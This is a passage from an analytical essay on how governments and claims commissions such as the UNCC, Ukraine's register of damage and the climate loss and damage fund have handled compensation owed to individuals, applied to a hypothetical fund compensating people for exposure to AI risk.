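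The law has moved some way towards treating the state as a trustee, at least when a court has measured a single person's loss. It has changed much less for lump-sum settlements.

### Korea and Japan

Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and during the Second World War it put large numbers of Koreans to work in its mines, shipyards and steel mills. The two governments settled the resulting claims in 1965. According to *Yeo Woon Taek v. New Nippon Steel Corporation* (2019), a commentary on the later litigation, Japan agreed to provide a $300 million grant over ten years and $200 million in loans, and both governments confirmed that the problem of claims between the two countries and their nationals was "settled completely and finally". Japanese negotiators had raised the possibility of paying individuals during talks in 1961, but the Korean negotiators answered that their own government would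 handle such payments domestically.

South Korea was slow to pay its citizens and paid them little. The first payments came in 1975, according to The Korea Herald, and by 1977 the families of 8,552 people who died in forced labour abroad had received 300,000 won each, or about $620. Korean negotiators had asked Japan for $1,650 per death. The payments totalled about $5.3 million, less than 2% of Japan's grant. Labourers who had come home alive got nothing. According to The Korea Times (2009), the government later said that President Park Chung-hee had used the settlement money for economic development, including the steelmaker POSCO.

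The labourers' claims helped to pay for a steelworks that benefited all Koreans, including those whom Japan had never conscripted. The steelworks may well have been an excellent investment, and most Koreans are far richer today than their grandparents were, but that doesn't make it compensation for the labourers.

It was also unclear whether the treaty had ended the labourers' own claims. *The 1965 "Korea-Japan Claims Settlement Agreement" and Individuals' Claims Rights* (Park, 2001) collects statements in which Japanese officials told their parliament that the two states had given up only diplomatic protection. The foreign minister said this in 1965, while parliament was considering the treaty, and a senior official repeated it in 1991. Japan read its 1951 peace treaty the same way, and the claims it had waived in that treaty included those of its own citizens.

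Two former steelworkers sued in Japan in 1997 and finally lost in 2003. They then sued in Seoul with two others. In 2012 the South Korean Supreme Court held that the treaty didn't cover claims arising from illegal colonial rule, and that a state could not extinguish a citizen's claim without the citizen's consent. In October 2018, when only one of the four men was still alive, it confirmed an award of 100 million won, about $84,000, for each of them. Adjusted for inflation, this was roughly thirty times what the families of the dead had received in the 1970s.

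The Embassy of Japan in Washington maintains that the treaty settled everything and that the 2018 judgment violates it. This is compatible with the officials' statements if a person can keep a right but lose the ability to sue on it. Japan's own Supreme Court held roughly that about Chinese forced labourers in 2007, but such a right is of little use to an elderly steelworker.

South Korea's government tried to end the dispute in 2023. *Korea's solution to forced labor issue draws backlash from victims* describes the plan, under which a Korean public foundation would pay the court awards with money from companies, such as POSCO, that had benefited from the 1965 treaty. This has a certain logic, since those companies had received benefits that the labourers had not. Most of the claimants who had won in 2018 took the money, but others objected that the Japanese companies should pay.

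The litigation continued in late 2026. In August the Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel to pay 80 million won to the family of a man who had died in 1989, but the company still refused to pay such awards voluntarily, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court orders Nippon Steel to pay another forced labor* (2026). Japan protested after a ruling against Mitsubishi Heavy Industries on 30 October. It was the ninth time since December 2023 that Japan's foreign ministry had announced such final rulings, according to 日本時事新聞's *韓国大法院、三菱重工に賠償命じる判決確定 政府は韓国側に申し入れ* (2026). Mitsubishi lost again in November. The claimant, a forced labourer at a Nagasaki shipyard who survived the atomic bomb, had already died, 윤 (2026) reports in *일제 강제동원 피해자, 미쓰비시 상대 손배소 최종 승소*.

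The two governments repeated part of the mistake in 2015, when they announced a final settlement for the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military had forced into brothels. Japan put 1 billion yen into a fund for survivors. According to the Deccan Herald, South Korea later effectively nullified the deal because the victims had not consented. One family then tried to collect a court award against Japan from the money Japan had put into the fund. *법원 “화해치유재단 日 출연금 추심 못해… 외교로 풀어야”* (홍, 2026) reports that a Korean court refused in July 2026, and its headline gives the court's view that diplomacy should resolve the matter.

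### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and American lawyers soon filed suits for the victims in the United States. In 1985 India's parliament passed a law that gave the central government the exclusive right to represent every victim, in India and abroad. The effect on the victims was similar to that of diplomatic protection, although the government was claiming against a company rather than a state and relied on its own statute.

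There were good reasons for the law. Many of the victims were poor and ill, and few could have fought a multinational company on their own. A federal judge in New York sent the cases back to India in 1986, so the victims would have had to fight there anyway. The government sued in Bhopal and eventually demanded about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, without consulting the victims, it settled for $470 million, about a seventh of that. The Indian Supreme Court approved the deal, which also ended the criminal cases.

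The government had another interest in the outcome, because public financial institutions in India owned roughly a fifth of the subsidiary. The victims' lawyers argued that the government should not represent people who might have claims against it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that nobody else was in a position to represent the victims, but said they should have had a hearing before the settlement. When the court reviewed the deal in 1991, it reopened the criminal cases but left the $470 million settlement unchanged, and told the government to make up any shortfall.

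The sum was too small partly because the Court had underestimated the number of victims. It had assumed about 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries, but claims tribunals accepted 5,295 deaths and more than half a million minor injuries. The money therefore had to cover over five times as many people as planned, at an average of about $820 each. Most of the injured received 25,000 rupees in the 1990s, then worth around $800. They received about the same amount again after 2004, because a large part of the fund had earned interest in the bank while the rupee fell.

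In 2010 the Indian government asked the Supreme Court to reopen its Bhopal settlement and make Union Carbide's successors pay more. The Court refused in 2023, pointing out that the government had never bought the insurance for future victims that the Court had told it to buy in 1991. The settlement remained final for Union Carbide, so the victims' remaining complaint was against their own government.

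### Two routes in Abidjan

In August 2006 a ship chartered by the oil trader Trafigura unloaded chemical waste in Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, and a local contractor dumped it around the city. More than 100,000 people sought medical help, and the Ivorian authorities attributed at least 15 deaths to the waste. Trafigura denied that the waste could have done such harm. The government settled with Trafigura while thousands of residents sued the company in London, so the case is the best available comparison between a government settlement and a suit by the victims themselves.

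| | Government settlement | London group action |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2007 | September 2009 |
| Total | 95 billion CFA francs (about $200 million) | £30 million |
| Recipients | The state, for itself, the clean-up and some 95,000 registered victims | About 30,000 claimants |
| Payment to a typical victim | 200,000 CFA francs (about £200) | About £1,000 |
| Main failure | Many registered victims went unpaid | About 6,000 claimants lost their shares |

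The government was faster and got more money. It also gave up its right to prosecute Trafigura and released the company's executives from prison. A villager with a sore throat could not offer the company either of these things, and had no say in whether the government did.

The claimants in London did better individually. Their solicitors, Leigh Day, moved the compensation to a bank in Abidjan, but a man who claimed to lead an association of the victims persuaded an Ivorian court to hand the fund over to his group. Most of the claimants eventually got their money, but about £6 million disappeared. In 2016 an English judge held that Leigh Day had been negligent in moving the money to Côte d'Ivoire without properly weighing the risk. Paying individuals through a private lawyer had not settled who may act for them, since the people who took the money had posed as the victims' representatives.

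In 2023, seventeen years after the dumping, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Côte d'Ivoire had violated the victims' rights and ordered it to set up a compensation fund.

### When the treasury takes its cut

A more recent case suggests how much compensation can go missing when it passes through a government. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for the war of 1998 to 2003, including $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources (UN News 2022). Uganda had paid $195 million by 2024, according to Justice Info's *DRC*, and in 2025 a Congolese research group accused officials of siphoning off the victims' money.

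Some of the missing money may have an innocent explanation. Justice Info's *FRIVAO* reports that about $103 million of the first $130 million reached the victims' fund. The Congolese state kept the other fifth, partly for damage to natural resources, which made up a similar share of the award. But KT Press (2026), a Rwandan outlet and so unlikely to be neutral on Congolese affairs, reports that a former justice minister has since been convicted in connection with the embezzlement of nearly $20 million. That is nearly a third of one of Uganda's $65 million annual payments. Uganda is paying off its debt on schedule regardless of what happens to the money in Kinshasa.

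### Satellites and other hazardous activities

States have written treaties on compensation for particular dangerous technologies, including nuclear power and spaceflight. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, states claim from one another. A state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. This includes private rockets that take off from the state's territory. An injured person's government has a year to present the claim through diplomatic channels, and the person doesn't have to try the local courts first. If that government doesn't claim, the state where the damage happened may do so, and after that the state where the person lives. If the two sides can't agree within a year, either can ask for a claims commission, whose decision binds them only if they have agreed that it will.

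The convention's one real test came in January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, claimed C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981. Nobody was hurt, so the money belonged to Canada under any theory of who should be compensated. The case shows that a state can collect from a superpower without proving fault, but may have to accept half of what it claimed.

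The convention protects only foreigners, so a person whose own country launched the rocket can't use it. It doesn't stop anyone from suing in the launching state's courts, but the government of a person who sues can't then claim for the same damage.

In 2006, the same year it adopted its articles on diplomatic protection, the International Law Commission took a different approach in its principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities. The principles cover lawful but dangerous activities that harm people across a border. They define a victim as any person or state that suffers damage, so a farmer and a government can each have a claim. Under the principles, the operator should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or other financial security. If this doesn't cover the loss, an industry fund or the state should help make up the difference. Foreign victims should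 also have access to the courts of the country where the activity took place, on the same terms as its own citizens.

These principles are more consistent than the space treaty with the conclusion that the main claim belongs to persons. However, they are not binding, and like the treaty they apply only after somebody has suffered damage.

### What a government adds and what it costs

The usual argument for letting governments settle, which has considerable merit, is that they have more power than their citizens. The steelworkers won nothing in Japan, and no Canadian trapper could have made the Soviet Union pay. A government can threaten to prosecute or to withhold a permit, and it can hire experts before any compensation is paid. The other side also has reason to deal with a government, because one settlement is much cheaper to negotiate than 30,000 and ends the matter permanently.

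But a strong representative is useful only if it wants what its clients want. Park wanted steelworks and Japanese investment, and India presumably wanted to remain attractive to foreign companies. Such aims can be respectable, but a government can use the victims' claims to pursue them and call the result compensation. When it settles for a lump sum, nobody can easily see what it traded away.

Speed also depends on whether one measures the time until a government settles or the time until victims are paid. Côte d'Ivoire took six months to settle and India a little over four years, which is quick for a mass disaster. But Korean families waited ten years after the treaty for their first payment, and people in Bhopal were still receiving money from the 1989 settlement more than fifteen years later. Some of this delay comes from having to prove individual injuries, and a scheme that paid everyone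 the same amount would avoid that part.

The lack of victims' consent seems the most important omission, because it is connected with the others. If victims had taken part, someone might have told the Indian negotiators that they were counting far too few of the injured. Lack of consent was also the stated reason for abandoning the 2015 deal, and one of the Korean court's reasons for ruling that the steelworkers could still bring claims. Herero and Nama leaders made a similar complaint about the 2021 declaration on genocide that Germany negotiated with the Namibian government. A settlement that leaves out the people concerned may therefore be less final than the payer expected.

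This suggests that a state can negotiate for its citizens, but the agreement should fix what each person receives. The UN Compensation Commission partly followed this approach by making awards to individuals for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Keeping governments out would not necessarily protect claimants, since those in Abidjan had their own lawyers and still lost a fifth of the money.

### Settling a claim for exposure to AI risk

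Azerbaijan couldn't simply use diplomatic protection for the girl, because it would have to show that another state had injured her by breaking international law. A private company has put her in danger, and it may never injure her. States do have a duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't cause serious harm abroad, but Azerbaijan would have to prove that the United States, for example, had failed in that duty. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that liability rules tied to national territory are increasingly inadequate for AI harms that cross borders, and that a binding global regime faces large political and economic obstacles. A government would more likely make a deal with the developer or its home state.

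This would be easier than Bhopal in one respect, because there are no injuries to assess and everyone in the country has roughly the same claim. If the agreement set aside $122 for each of Azerbaijan's roughly ten million people, the total would be about $1.2 billion, and the girl's share would be a definite amount. This would largely remove Parker's reason for treating lump sums differently. The girl, or somebody acting for her, could ask the treasury where her $122 had gone. The agreement would still have to require the treasury to answer, since Article 19 only recommends that it pay the money over.

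The wording of the release would matter much more than usual. A company that pays for exposure will want to close "all claims arising from advanced AI", and a government short of cash might sign. If a disaster then killed the girl's parents but not her, the company could say that Azerbaijan had settled her claim years earlier for $122. The 1965 treaty led to sixty years of argument over what two governments had meant to settle, even though the events it dealt with had already happened. A release for AI risk should therefore cover only the danger itself, and only for a stated period, so that a payment for the danger from this year's systems doesn't license whatever the company builds in ten years.

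A government can't practically ask ten million people to agree to a settlement, but it could publish the terms and hold hearings before signing, as the Indian court thought India's government should have done. It could also let people refuse the money and keep their claim. Few would bother to refuse $122, but those who did could sue. A developer might prefer a few thousand lawsuits to a settlement that a later court could set aside for everyone.

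Delay would be worse for AI risk than in the earlier cases, because the payment is supposed to come in advance. A Korean family that received its money ten years late was still compensated for a death. If the dangerous period for AI lasts five years and the money takes ten, people would bear the whole risk before being paid, and if things went badly they would never be paid.

A government may also want other things from an AI company. Azerbaijan might accept cheap access to a powerful model for its ministries instead of the $1.2 billion. That could be a good bargain for the country, as the steelworks was for Korea, but the girl would lose her claim.

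Finally, diplomatic protection works only against foreigners. About 1.75 billion people, a little over a fifth of the world's population, live in the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. No foreign ministry would take up their claims against developers in their own country, and an AI version of the Space Liability Convention would exclude those claims too. Their own governments would have to claim from companies that they tax, regulate and often buy from. Indian victims were in a similar position in 1985, when their government took over their claims against a company it partly owned.

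## Claims commissions that make awards to persons

A claims commission can decide what each person should receive before any government handles the money. The main example is the UN Compensation Commission (UNCC), which the Security Council created in 1991 to compensate victims of Iraq's seven-month occupation of Kuwait. It made awards to individuals but relied on their governments to file the claims and pass on the money, which the governments had no right to spend on anything else.

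### From claim form to award

A Sri Lankan cleaner who fled Kuwait in August 1990 and left her savings behind could not have applied to the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) herself. She would have given a form to her government, which would have sent it to Geneva with thousands of others. According to the UNCC's *The Claims*, nearly a hundred governments filed for their citizens, their companies or themselves. They and a few UN agencies submitted about 2.69 million claims, seeking $352.5 billion. The UNCC made about 1.5 million awards, totaling $52.4 billion.

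The cleaner's claim would fall into category A, for people who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait. Wooldridge and Elias, who both worked at the UNCC, describe how it handled such claims in *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission* (2003). The UNCC paid a fixed $2,500 to an individual or $5,000 to a family, and asked only for simple evidence that the person had left and when. Category B worked the same way for serious injuries and the deaths of close relatives, with up to $10,000 per family. Neither category required claimants to prove the size of their loss.

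When everyone receives a fixed sum, someone who lost a suitcase gets as much as someone who lost twenty years of savings. The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) therefore let people accept the fixed $2,500 as interim relief and claim more in another category if they provided better evidence. It also paid a higher sum, $8,000, to families who agreed not to file other individual claims.

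UNCC figures show how the awards were divided:

| Category | Type of loss | Claims | Awards | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Having to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 923,158 | 852,499 | $3.15 billion |
| B | Serious injury, or a close relative's death | 5,734 | 3,935 | $0.01 billion |
| C | Individual losses up to $100,000 | 1,738,237 | 672,452 | $5.19 billion |
| D | Individual losses above $100,000 | 11,915 | 10,343 | $3.35 billion |
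| E and F | Losses of companies, governments and international organisations | 7,087 | 4,390 | $40.69 billion |

Individuals received almost all of the UNCC's awards but only about 22% of the money. Sixty-seven awards to the oil sector came to $21.5 billion, nearly twice what all individuals received. But the UNCC did give individuals priority. It paid nothing in categories D, E and F until every successful claimant in categories A, B and C had been allotted $2,500. By 1999 it had sent governments $3.25 billion for about 1.5 million of these claimants.

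### Checking claims in bulk

Category C needed more work because a single claim could combine more than twenty kinds of loss, from a stolen car to unpaid wages. UNCC's *Letter dated 6 June 1996 from the President of the Governing Council* (1996) puts the number of these claims at about 430,000, excluding one very large claim from Egypt. Each claim contained around three losses, so the UNCC had up to 1.3 million items to assess. Egypt and Kuwait sent most of their claims electronically, but the other 165,000 or so arrived with about 7 million pages of paper.

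A panel of three commissioners used its first 2,873 claims to work out general rules on evidence and value. Staff entered the remaining claims in a database and searched it for people who had filed twice. For common losses, the panel examined samples and applied the results to similar claims, or used statistical models to estimate reasonable amounts. This let it deal with more than 62,000 claims in its second batch, worth over $425 million. It left injuries, deaths and other difficult cases for closer individual review.

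The category A panel defended sampling by arguing that individual hearings would cause unacceptable delay and expense when many claims raise the same questions. This is a good argument when claims are small. A cleaner who waits fifteen years for an exact award of $2,900 is probably worse off than one who gets an approximate award of $2,500 after five years.

Egypt's central bank submitted one consolidated claim for 915,527 workers, mostly over wages they had tried to send home from Iraq. The claim contained about 1.24 million items worth $491 million. The UNCC accepted 223,817 of them and awarded $84.4 million, or about $377 each. Many of the refusals probably concerned debts from before the invasion, which the Security Council had left to other channels. Outside the Egyptian claim, about nine in ten category C claims succeeded.

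Consolidated filing spared the workers a great deal of paperwork, since the bank had records they would have struggled to assemble, but it also left them dependent on those records.

### Getting the money past the government

After the UNCC's Governing Council approved the awards the panel had recommended, the UNCC paid the money to the government that had filed the claims. For confidentiality, it gave the list of individual awards only to that government, so our cleaner would have had to learn the amount of her award from the Sri Lankan government.

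UNCC's *Distribution of Compensation Awards by Submitting Entities* sets out what the government then had to do:

1. Pay the claimants within six months of receiving the money.
2. Report on the payments within another three months.
3. Deduct no more than its actual costs, up to 1.5% of an award in categories A to C and 3% in the others. On a $2,500 award, the maximum was $37.50.
4. Return any money it had not distributed within twelve months, for example because it couldn't find the claimant.

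If a government failed to report or to return money on time, the UNCC suspended further payments to it. Until 30 September 2006, the UNCC kept returned money and sent it back if the government later found the claimant. Claimants found after that date got nothing.

The results look good. About $50.2 million, less than 0.1% of all the money awarded, was never paid, mainly because nobody had located the claimants by the deadline. The unpaid share was higher in category A, at 1.1%, or $34.4 million. The UNCC also reports that every government and agency followed the rules on fees.

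However, these are the UNCC's own figures, based on what governments reported, so they would not show whether an official had kept a worker's $2,500 and reported it as delivered. The rule on returning money dates from 1998, and governments had to supply audit certificates only from late 2003. By then the UNCC had finished paying the ordinary claims in categories A and C, so the audits came too late for most small claimants. The system was still far stricter than the arrangements for Korean labourers, whose government could legally spend most of the settlement on something else.

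The worst delays came before the money reached any government. Iraq was supposed to contribute up to 30% of its oil revenue, but for years it refused to sell oil on the UN's terms. By mid-1996 the UNCC had approved claims from about 280,000 people in categories A and C, but it didn't have the $602 million it needed for their first payments. It paid the injury and death claims largely from its operating budget, and later that year it almost ran out of money to operate. Iraqi oil exports resumed in December 1996. The UNCC finished paying the ordinary A and C claims in September 2000, ten years after the invasion.

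### People with no government to file for them

A system that takes claims only from governments leaves out people whom no government regards as its own. The UNCC's *Guidelines relating to paragraph 19 of the Criteria for Expedited Processing* (1991), known as Decision 5, names Palestinians as the largest such group and also mentions stateless people still in Kuwait or stuck at its borders. It gives the international community, represented by the UNCC, overall responsibility for protecting their interests.

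Under Decision 5, a substitute for the claimant's government would distribute the forms, submit the claims and make the payments. Having the substitute make the payments was sensible, since a person whose government won't file a claim can hardly rely on that government to deliver the award. Thirteen offices of the UN Development Programme, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees, took on the work.

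Many Palestinians still missed the deadline. Some who lived in Kuwait and held Jordanian passports travelled to Jordan to file, but officials there turned them away because the Kuwaiti residence permits in their passports showed that they lived elsewhere. Lebanon accepted claims from Palestinians with Lebanese travel documents, but only at its foreign ministry and its embassy in Kuwait.

In December 2001 the UNCC opened a late-claims programme for Palestinians who had lacked a "full and effective opportunity" to file on time. The Palestinian Authority submitted the claims. UNCC's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (2004) explains how the panel decided who qualified. The panel first used database matching to find people who had already filed, then considered each remaining person's reason for being late. It accepted 406 of the 965 category C claims in one batch.

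The panel had reason to want evidence, because in one case seven unrelated claimants had all used a copy of an eighth person's passport. But some of the panel's distinctions were harsh. A person whom Jordan had turned away could qualify, while someone who stayed in Kuwait after hearing, correctly, that Jordan was refusing people like him could not. Nor could someone who had feared losing the right to live in Kuwait, because the permits allowed absences of up to six months.

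The Bedoun, stateless residents of Kuwait, waited even longer. In June 2004 the UNCC set up a special programme for them, and 31,868 of them received awards of $2,500 each, about $80 million in total. Kuwait's government submitted their claims, although it did not recognise them as citizens.

People in countries at war also had trouble filing on time. The United Nations Compensation Commission accepted 223 late claims from Bosnia and Herzegovina and nine from Somalia, but it rejected several thousand other requests to file late.

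### Ukraine's register

Russia can veto any Security Council resolution, so Ukraine could not get a commission like the UNCC after the invasion of February 2022. The UN General Assembly, which can recommend but not compel, called instead for a register of the damage. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, created one in 2023. Under the plan, the register collects claims, a claims commission will decide them, and a fund may eventually pay them.

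Individual Ukrainians file their own claims, mostly through Diia, the state's online portal, without having to ask a foreign ministry to take them up. The register opened in April 2024 for damaged homes and gradually added other kinds of loss. In February 2026 it began taking claims from people who had fled abroad, who number more than 6.8 million according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe opens Register of Damage to Ukrainians*. Businesses and public bodies could file from 29 April, according to the President of Ukraine's *The International Register of Damage Caused by Russia’s Aggression Against Ukraine* (2026). The last of the 43 categories, which include the state's claims for environmental damage and stolen natural resources, opened on 30 September.

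Filing through the portal is a real improvement on filing through ministries, but people who can't use it, or don't have the digital identity it requires, still depend on help from someone who can.

Cunningham (2026), in *Ukrainians counting the cost of war*, reports that the register had received 210,000 claims by late November 2026. The register checks claims more slowly than it receives them. The Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine opens new categories of claims for compensation* reports that by early September it had recorded about 58,000 of the nearly 190,000 claims received and was still reviewing the rest. Refugees alone far outnumber the claims filed by November. Ukraine's representative at the Council of Europe, Mykola Tochytskyi, said that many more people had suffered harm than had filed, and that trust would not grow until people saw a first payment.

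Naiduk (2026) notes in *War compensations for Ukrainians* that victims had received no compensation after more than four years of war, and that some were trying civil lawsuits instead.

The commission does not exist yet either. To enter into force, the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025) needs 25 ratifications, from members that together account for at least half of the register's 2025 budget. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) reports that 40 countries had signed by the start of October, but only nine countries and the European Union had ratified. About ten more said they would ratify soon. Germany's parliament had approved the treaty by mid-October, according to the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. Even if the last required ratification had come in December 2026, the convention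 could not have entered into force before April 2027.

Funding is the bigger problem. Under the convention, Russia is expected to fund the awards, and no other member has to. The *Explanatory Memorandum on Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, from Britain's foreign ministry (the FCDO), confirms that the treaty creates no compensation fund. The ministry expects to spend £1.28 million on the commission's running costs over the current budget period, and nothing on claims. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine opens international register of damage for Russian aggression* cites an assessment by the World Bank and others that put direct damage at $195.1 billion by the end of 2025, almost four times the total the UNCC awarded. Claimants also can't enforce an award in a member's courts unless that member's law expressly allows it.

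Two clauses in the convention strongly affect who finally gets the money. One leaves the method of payment for later, so a future assembly of members could send awards to people's bank accounts or to the government in Kyiv. The other allows Russia to join only if it funds the awards "or some other amount agreed to by Ukraine".

So Ukraine's government could still accept less from Russia than the total the commission awards. It might have no alternative in a peace negotiation, and partial payment is worth more than an unpaid award. But a widow in Kharkiv who had filed her own claim and won an award would then depend, much like the Korean labourers, on a bargain between two governments. The convention does not say how the claimants would share the shortfall.

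### What an AI fund could copy

Paying fixed sums without individual proof of loss suits AI risk even better than it suited the claims that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Those claimants had to prove they had left Kuwait or Iraq, while a girl in Azerbaijan, for example, wouldn't have to prove a departure to be compensated for AI risk. Everyone would also know the size of a share, so no ministry could keep it secret by holding the only list.

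The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) offered $8,000 to families who gave up their other claims. Like a broad release in a government settlement, this is a more dangerous model for an AI fund, because people might give up claims before they know the extent of their losses. Families who had fled Kuwait at least knew roughly what they had lost. The UNCC also treated its $2,500 payments as interim relief, which would suit an AI fund better.

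An AI compensation fund could also copy the order in which claims commissions pay. If money runs short, the fund should make a first payment to every person before it pays companies, governments or communities with additional claims. Otherwise a few large claimants with good lawyers could take most of the money while small claimants wait.

Substitute filers should be available from the first day. A fund that paid each treasury for its citizens might leave out a Rohingya family in a refugee camp in Bangladesh, because Myanmar denies them citizenship and Bangladesh doesn't count them as its own people. UNHCR could enrol and pay them. It should not require them to prove that both governments had refused, since that kind of test kept many Palestinians out of the late-claims programme. Substitutes wouldn't solve the harder case of a person whose government counts her as a citizen and then keeps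 her money.

The UNCC's rules are a good starting point for money that does go through treasuries, but they need some changes. A 1.5% fee on $122 is only $1.83, which wouldn't cover the cost of finding a girl in a mountain village, so the fund would have to pay for delivery separately or accept a much higher percentage. Suspending payments only works if more money is due, so a fund that paid everything at once would lose its main way to pressure governments. It could instead send a treasury half the money, check that it had reached the recipients, and then send the rest, though two deliveries cost more than one.

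The fund also shouldn't rely on governments' own reports that they have passed on the money. The UNCC used sampling to assess losses, and it would work just as well for checking payments. Investigators could ask 1,000 randomly chosen Azerbaijanis whether they had received their $122. If people felt safe enough to answer honestly, the survey would estimate the share who had been paid to within about three percentage points. That would easily reveal if a ministry had kept 20% of the money, but it might not reveal if one had kept 1%.

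### What an AI fund could not copy

The UNCC dealt with an event that had ended. Category A covered departures between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991, so the group of possible victims was fixed before anybody filed a claim. This let the UNCC set a deadline and eventually stop looking for people. With AI risk, more people can still be exposed, and nobody knows when the danger will end.

A fund that paid everyone in the world would also have about 3,000 recipients for every claim the UNCC received. In category A, 1.1% of the money went unpaid. If a fund failed to find the same share of its recipients, it would miss about 110,000 people in Azerbaijan, or 90 million worldwide. The real rate would probably be higher, because category A claimants had already come forward and filled in a form.

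It makes little sense to ask people to file a claim that everyone has. In Kuwait's case, claim forms helped the UNCC tell victims from everyone else. A form for AI risk would mostly separate people who hear about the fund and can cope with paperwork from those who don't or can't. It would be better to enrol people automatically from existing records and use claim forms for anyone missing from them, although matching records across the world is a large problem. The fund could hold unclaimed shares in people's names instead of cancelling them on a fixed date.

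Ukraine has a good reason to collect claims before it has money to pay them, because witnesses move away and builders clear the rubble. Exposure to AI risk leaves no comparable evidence to preserve. An AI fund would still need a list of people to pay, but it would gain much less from spending years on claims before it has the money.

The Security Council's power over Iraq is the hardest thing to replace. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council controlled its legal oil exports. From late 1996, buyers paid for the oil into a UN account, and the UN Compensation Commission took its percentage. Iraq still delayed most payments for more than five years by not selling oil.

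The Security Council has no comparable power over the leading AI developers, since the United States and China can both veto its resolutions. Without compulsion, an AI fund could end up in Ukraine's position, with a careful procedure for deciding awards but no one obliged to pay them. The most plausible substitute is a levy that the developers' home countries impose under their own tax laws before the profits arrive. A government elsewhere, such as Azerbaijan's, could only ask for such a levy.

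## Climate loss and damage: a fund built around states

Nobody can compel rich countries to pay for the damage their emissions do abroad, so poorer countries have spent decades trying to negotiate payment. They now have a fund, which deals almost entirely with governments.

*Loss and damage* is the harm from climate change that people don't prevent by cutting emissions or adapting. If the sea threatens a village on a low island, a sea wall is adaptation. If the wall is too low, the flooded houses are loss and damage, and so is the graveyard the villagers leave behind when they move. Negotiators call the houses an economic loss and the graveyard a non-economic one. Climate Funds Update (2026) cites an estimate that loss and damage in developing countries could total $447 billion to $894 billion a year by 2030.

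Climate change is a close comparison for AI risk. A few countries cause most of the danger. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2024* attributes 77% of 2023 greenhouse gas emissions to the G20 countries, excluding the African Union, and about 3% to the least developed countries. The danger reaches people everywhere, and hardly any of them could take an emitter to court, so their governments negotiate for them, as Azerbaijan's would for the girl.

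The main difference between a climate fund and an AI fund is that climate damage is already happening and falls unevenly, so a climate fund has to decide whose losses matter most. An AI fund that compensated people for exposure to extinction risk could treat everyone alike, and would have far fewer companies to collect from. But there would be no visible damage, such as flooded villages, to create pressure to pay.

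### Who runs the fund and who can apply

Governments agreed to create the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage at the 2022 UN climate conference and adopted its rules a year later in Dubai. Its board has 12 members from developed countries and 14 from developing ones. Members try to reach consensus and, if they can't, decide by a four-fifths majority, so neither side can outvote the other. The World Bank hosts the staff and acts as trustee for an interim four years.

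Communities and Indigenous peoples have no seats on the fund's board. Climate Funds Update describes an interim arrangement that lets nine observer groups each send one representative into the boardroom. These representatives can speak when the co-chairs allow it. At its July 2026 meeting, the board negotiated its main decisions in private.

The rules admit developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change, without listing them. *Who Qualifies for Loss and Damage Funding?* (Sakshi and Guy Jackson, allAfrica, 2026) traces the phrase to the UN climate convention of 1992, where it would have covered nearly all of Africa. At a 2007 conference in Bali, governments narrowed it to the least developed countries, small island states, and African countries affected by drought, desertification and floods. The fund has not settled on a definition. For now, any developing country's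 government can apply, including Azerbaijan's, but a family like the girl's cannot.

Suppose a flood destroys her village. The request would go through these steps:

1. Azerbaijan names a national authority or focal point, usually a ministry. Nearly 80 countries had done so by February 2026.
2. The focal point submits a request, or endorses in writing one that an agency submits for the country.
3. Outside consultants assess whether the country leads the project, whether it will have measurable results, and whether it fits with existing programmes.
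4. The government has up to a month to respond and revise the request.
5. The board decides, and the country signs an agreement with the World Bank.

The rules encourage governments to involve affected people, but the village has no formal role of its own. If the ministry prefers to rebuild a highway, the fund never receives a request from the village.

The founding rules list several routes for the money, which are at different stages:

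| Route | Who receives the money first | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited bodies | A UN agency, development bank or national body that another climate fund has already vetted | Open |
| Budget support through a development bank | The bank, which passes it to the treasury | Open |
| Direct budget support | The national treasury | Approved by the board, but in dispute with the World Bank |
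| Small grants | Community and Indigenous organisations | Policy still to come |

Developing countries particularly wanted direct budget support, which no other UN climate fund offers. According to the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*, the board opened this route in April 2026. But the World Bank's agreement with the fund requires recipients to have financial and environmental safeguards equivalent to those of development banks, and the Bank must be satisfied with how the board checks this. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Bank is not satisfied with the board's checks. The dispute also delayed a programme to help governments prepare their requests, because board members couldn't agree on who should sign the grants.

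Such checks are reasonable, given what happened to Uganda's payments in Kinshasa. But they favour bodies that already know the Bank's rules, so a development bank will generally qualify more easily than a provincial government, and a village council may be unable to qualify at all.

### The first round of funding

FRLD's *Decisions of the Board* (2025) sets out the terms of the first round, called the Barbados Implementation Modalities. The board set aside $250 million for 2025 and 2026, in grants of $5 million to $20 million each, with at least half of the money for small island states and the least developed countries. The board had difficulty agreeing, and in Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next*, one member recalls threatening to lock colleagues in the room until they decided.

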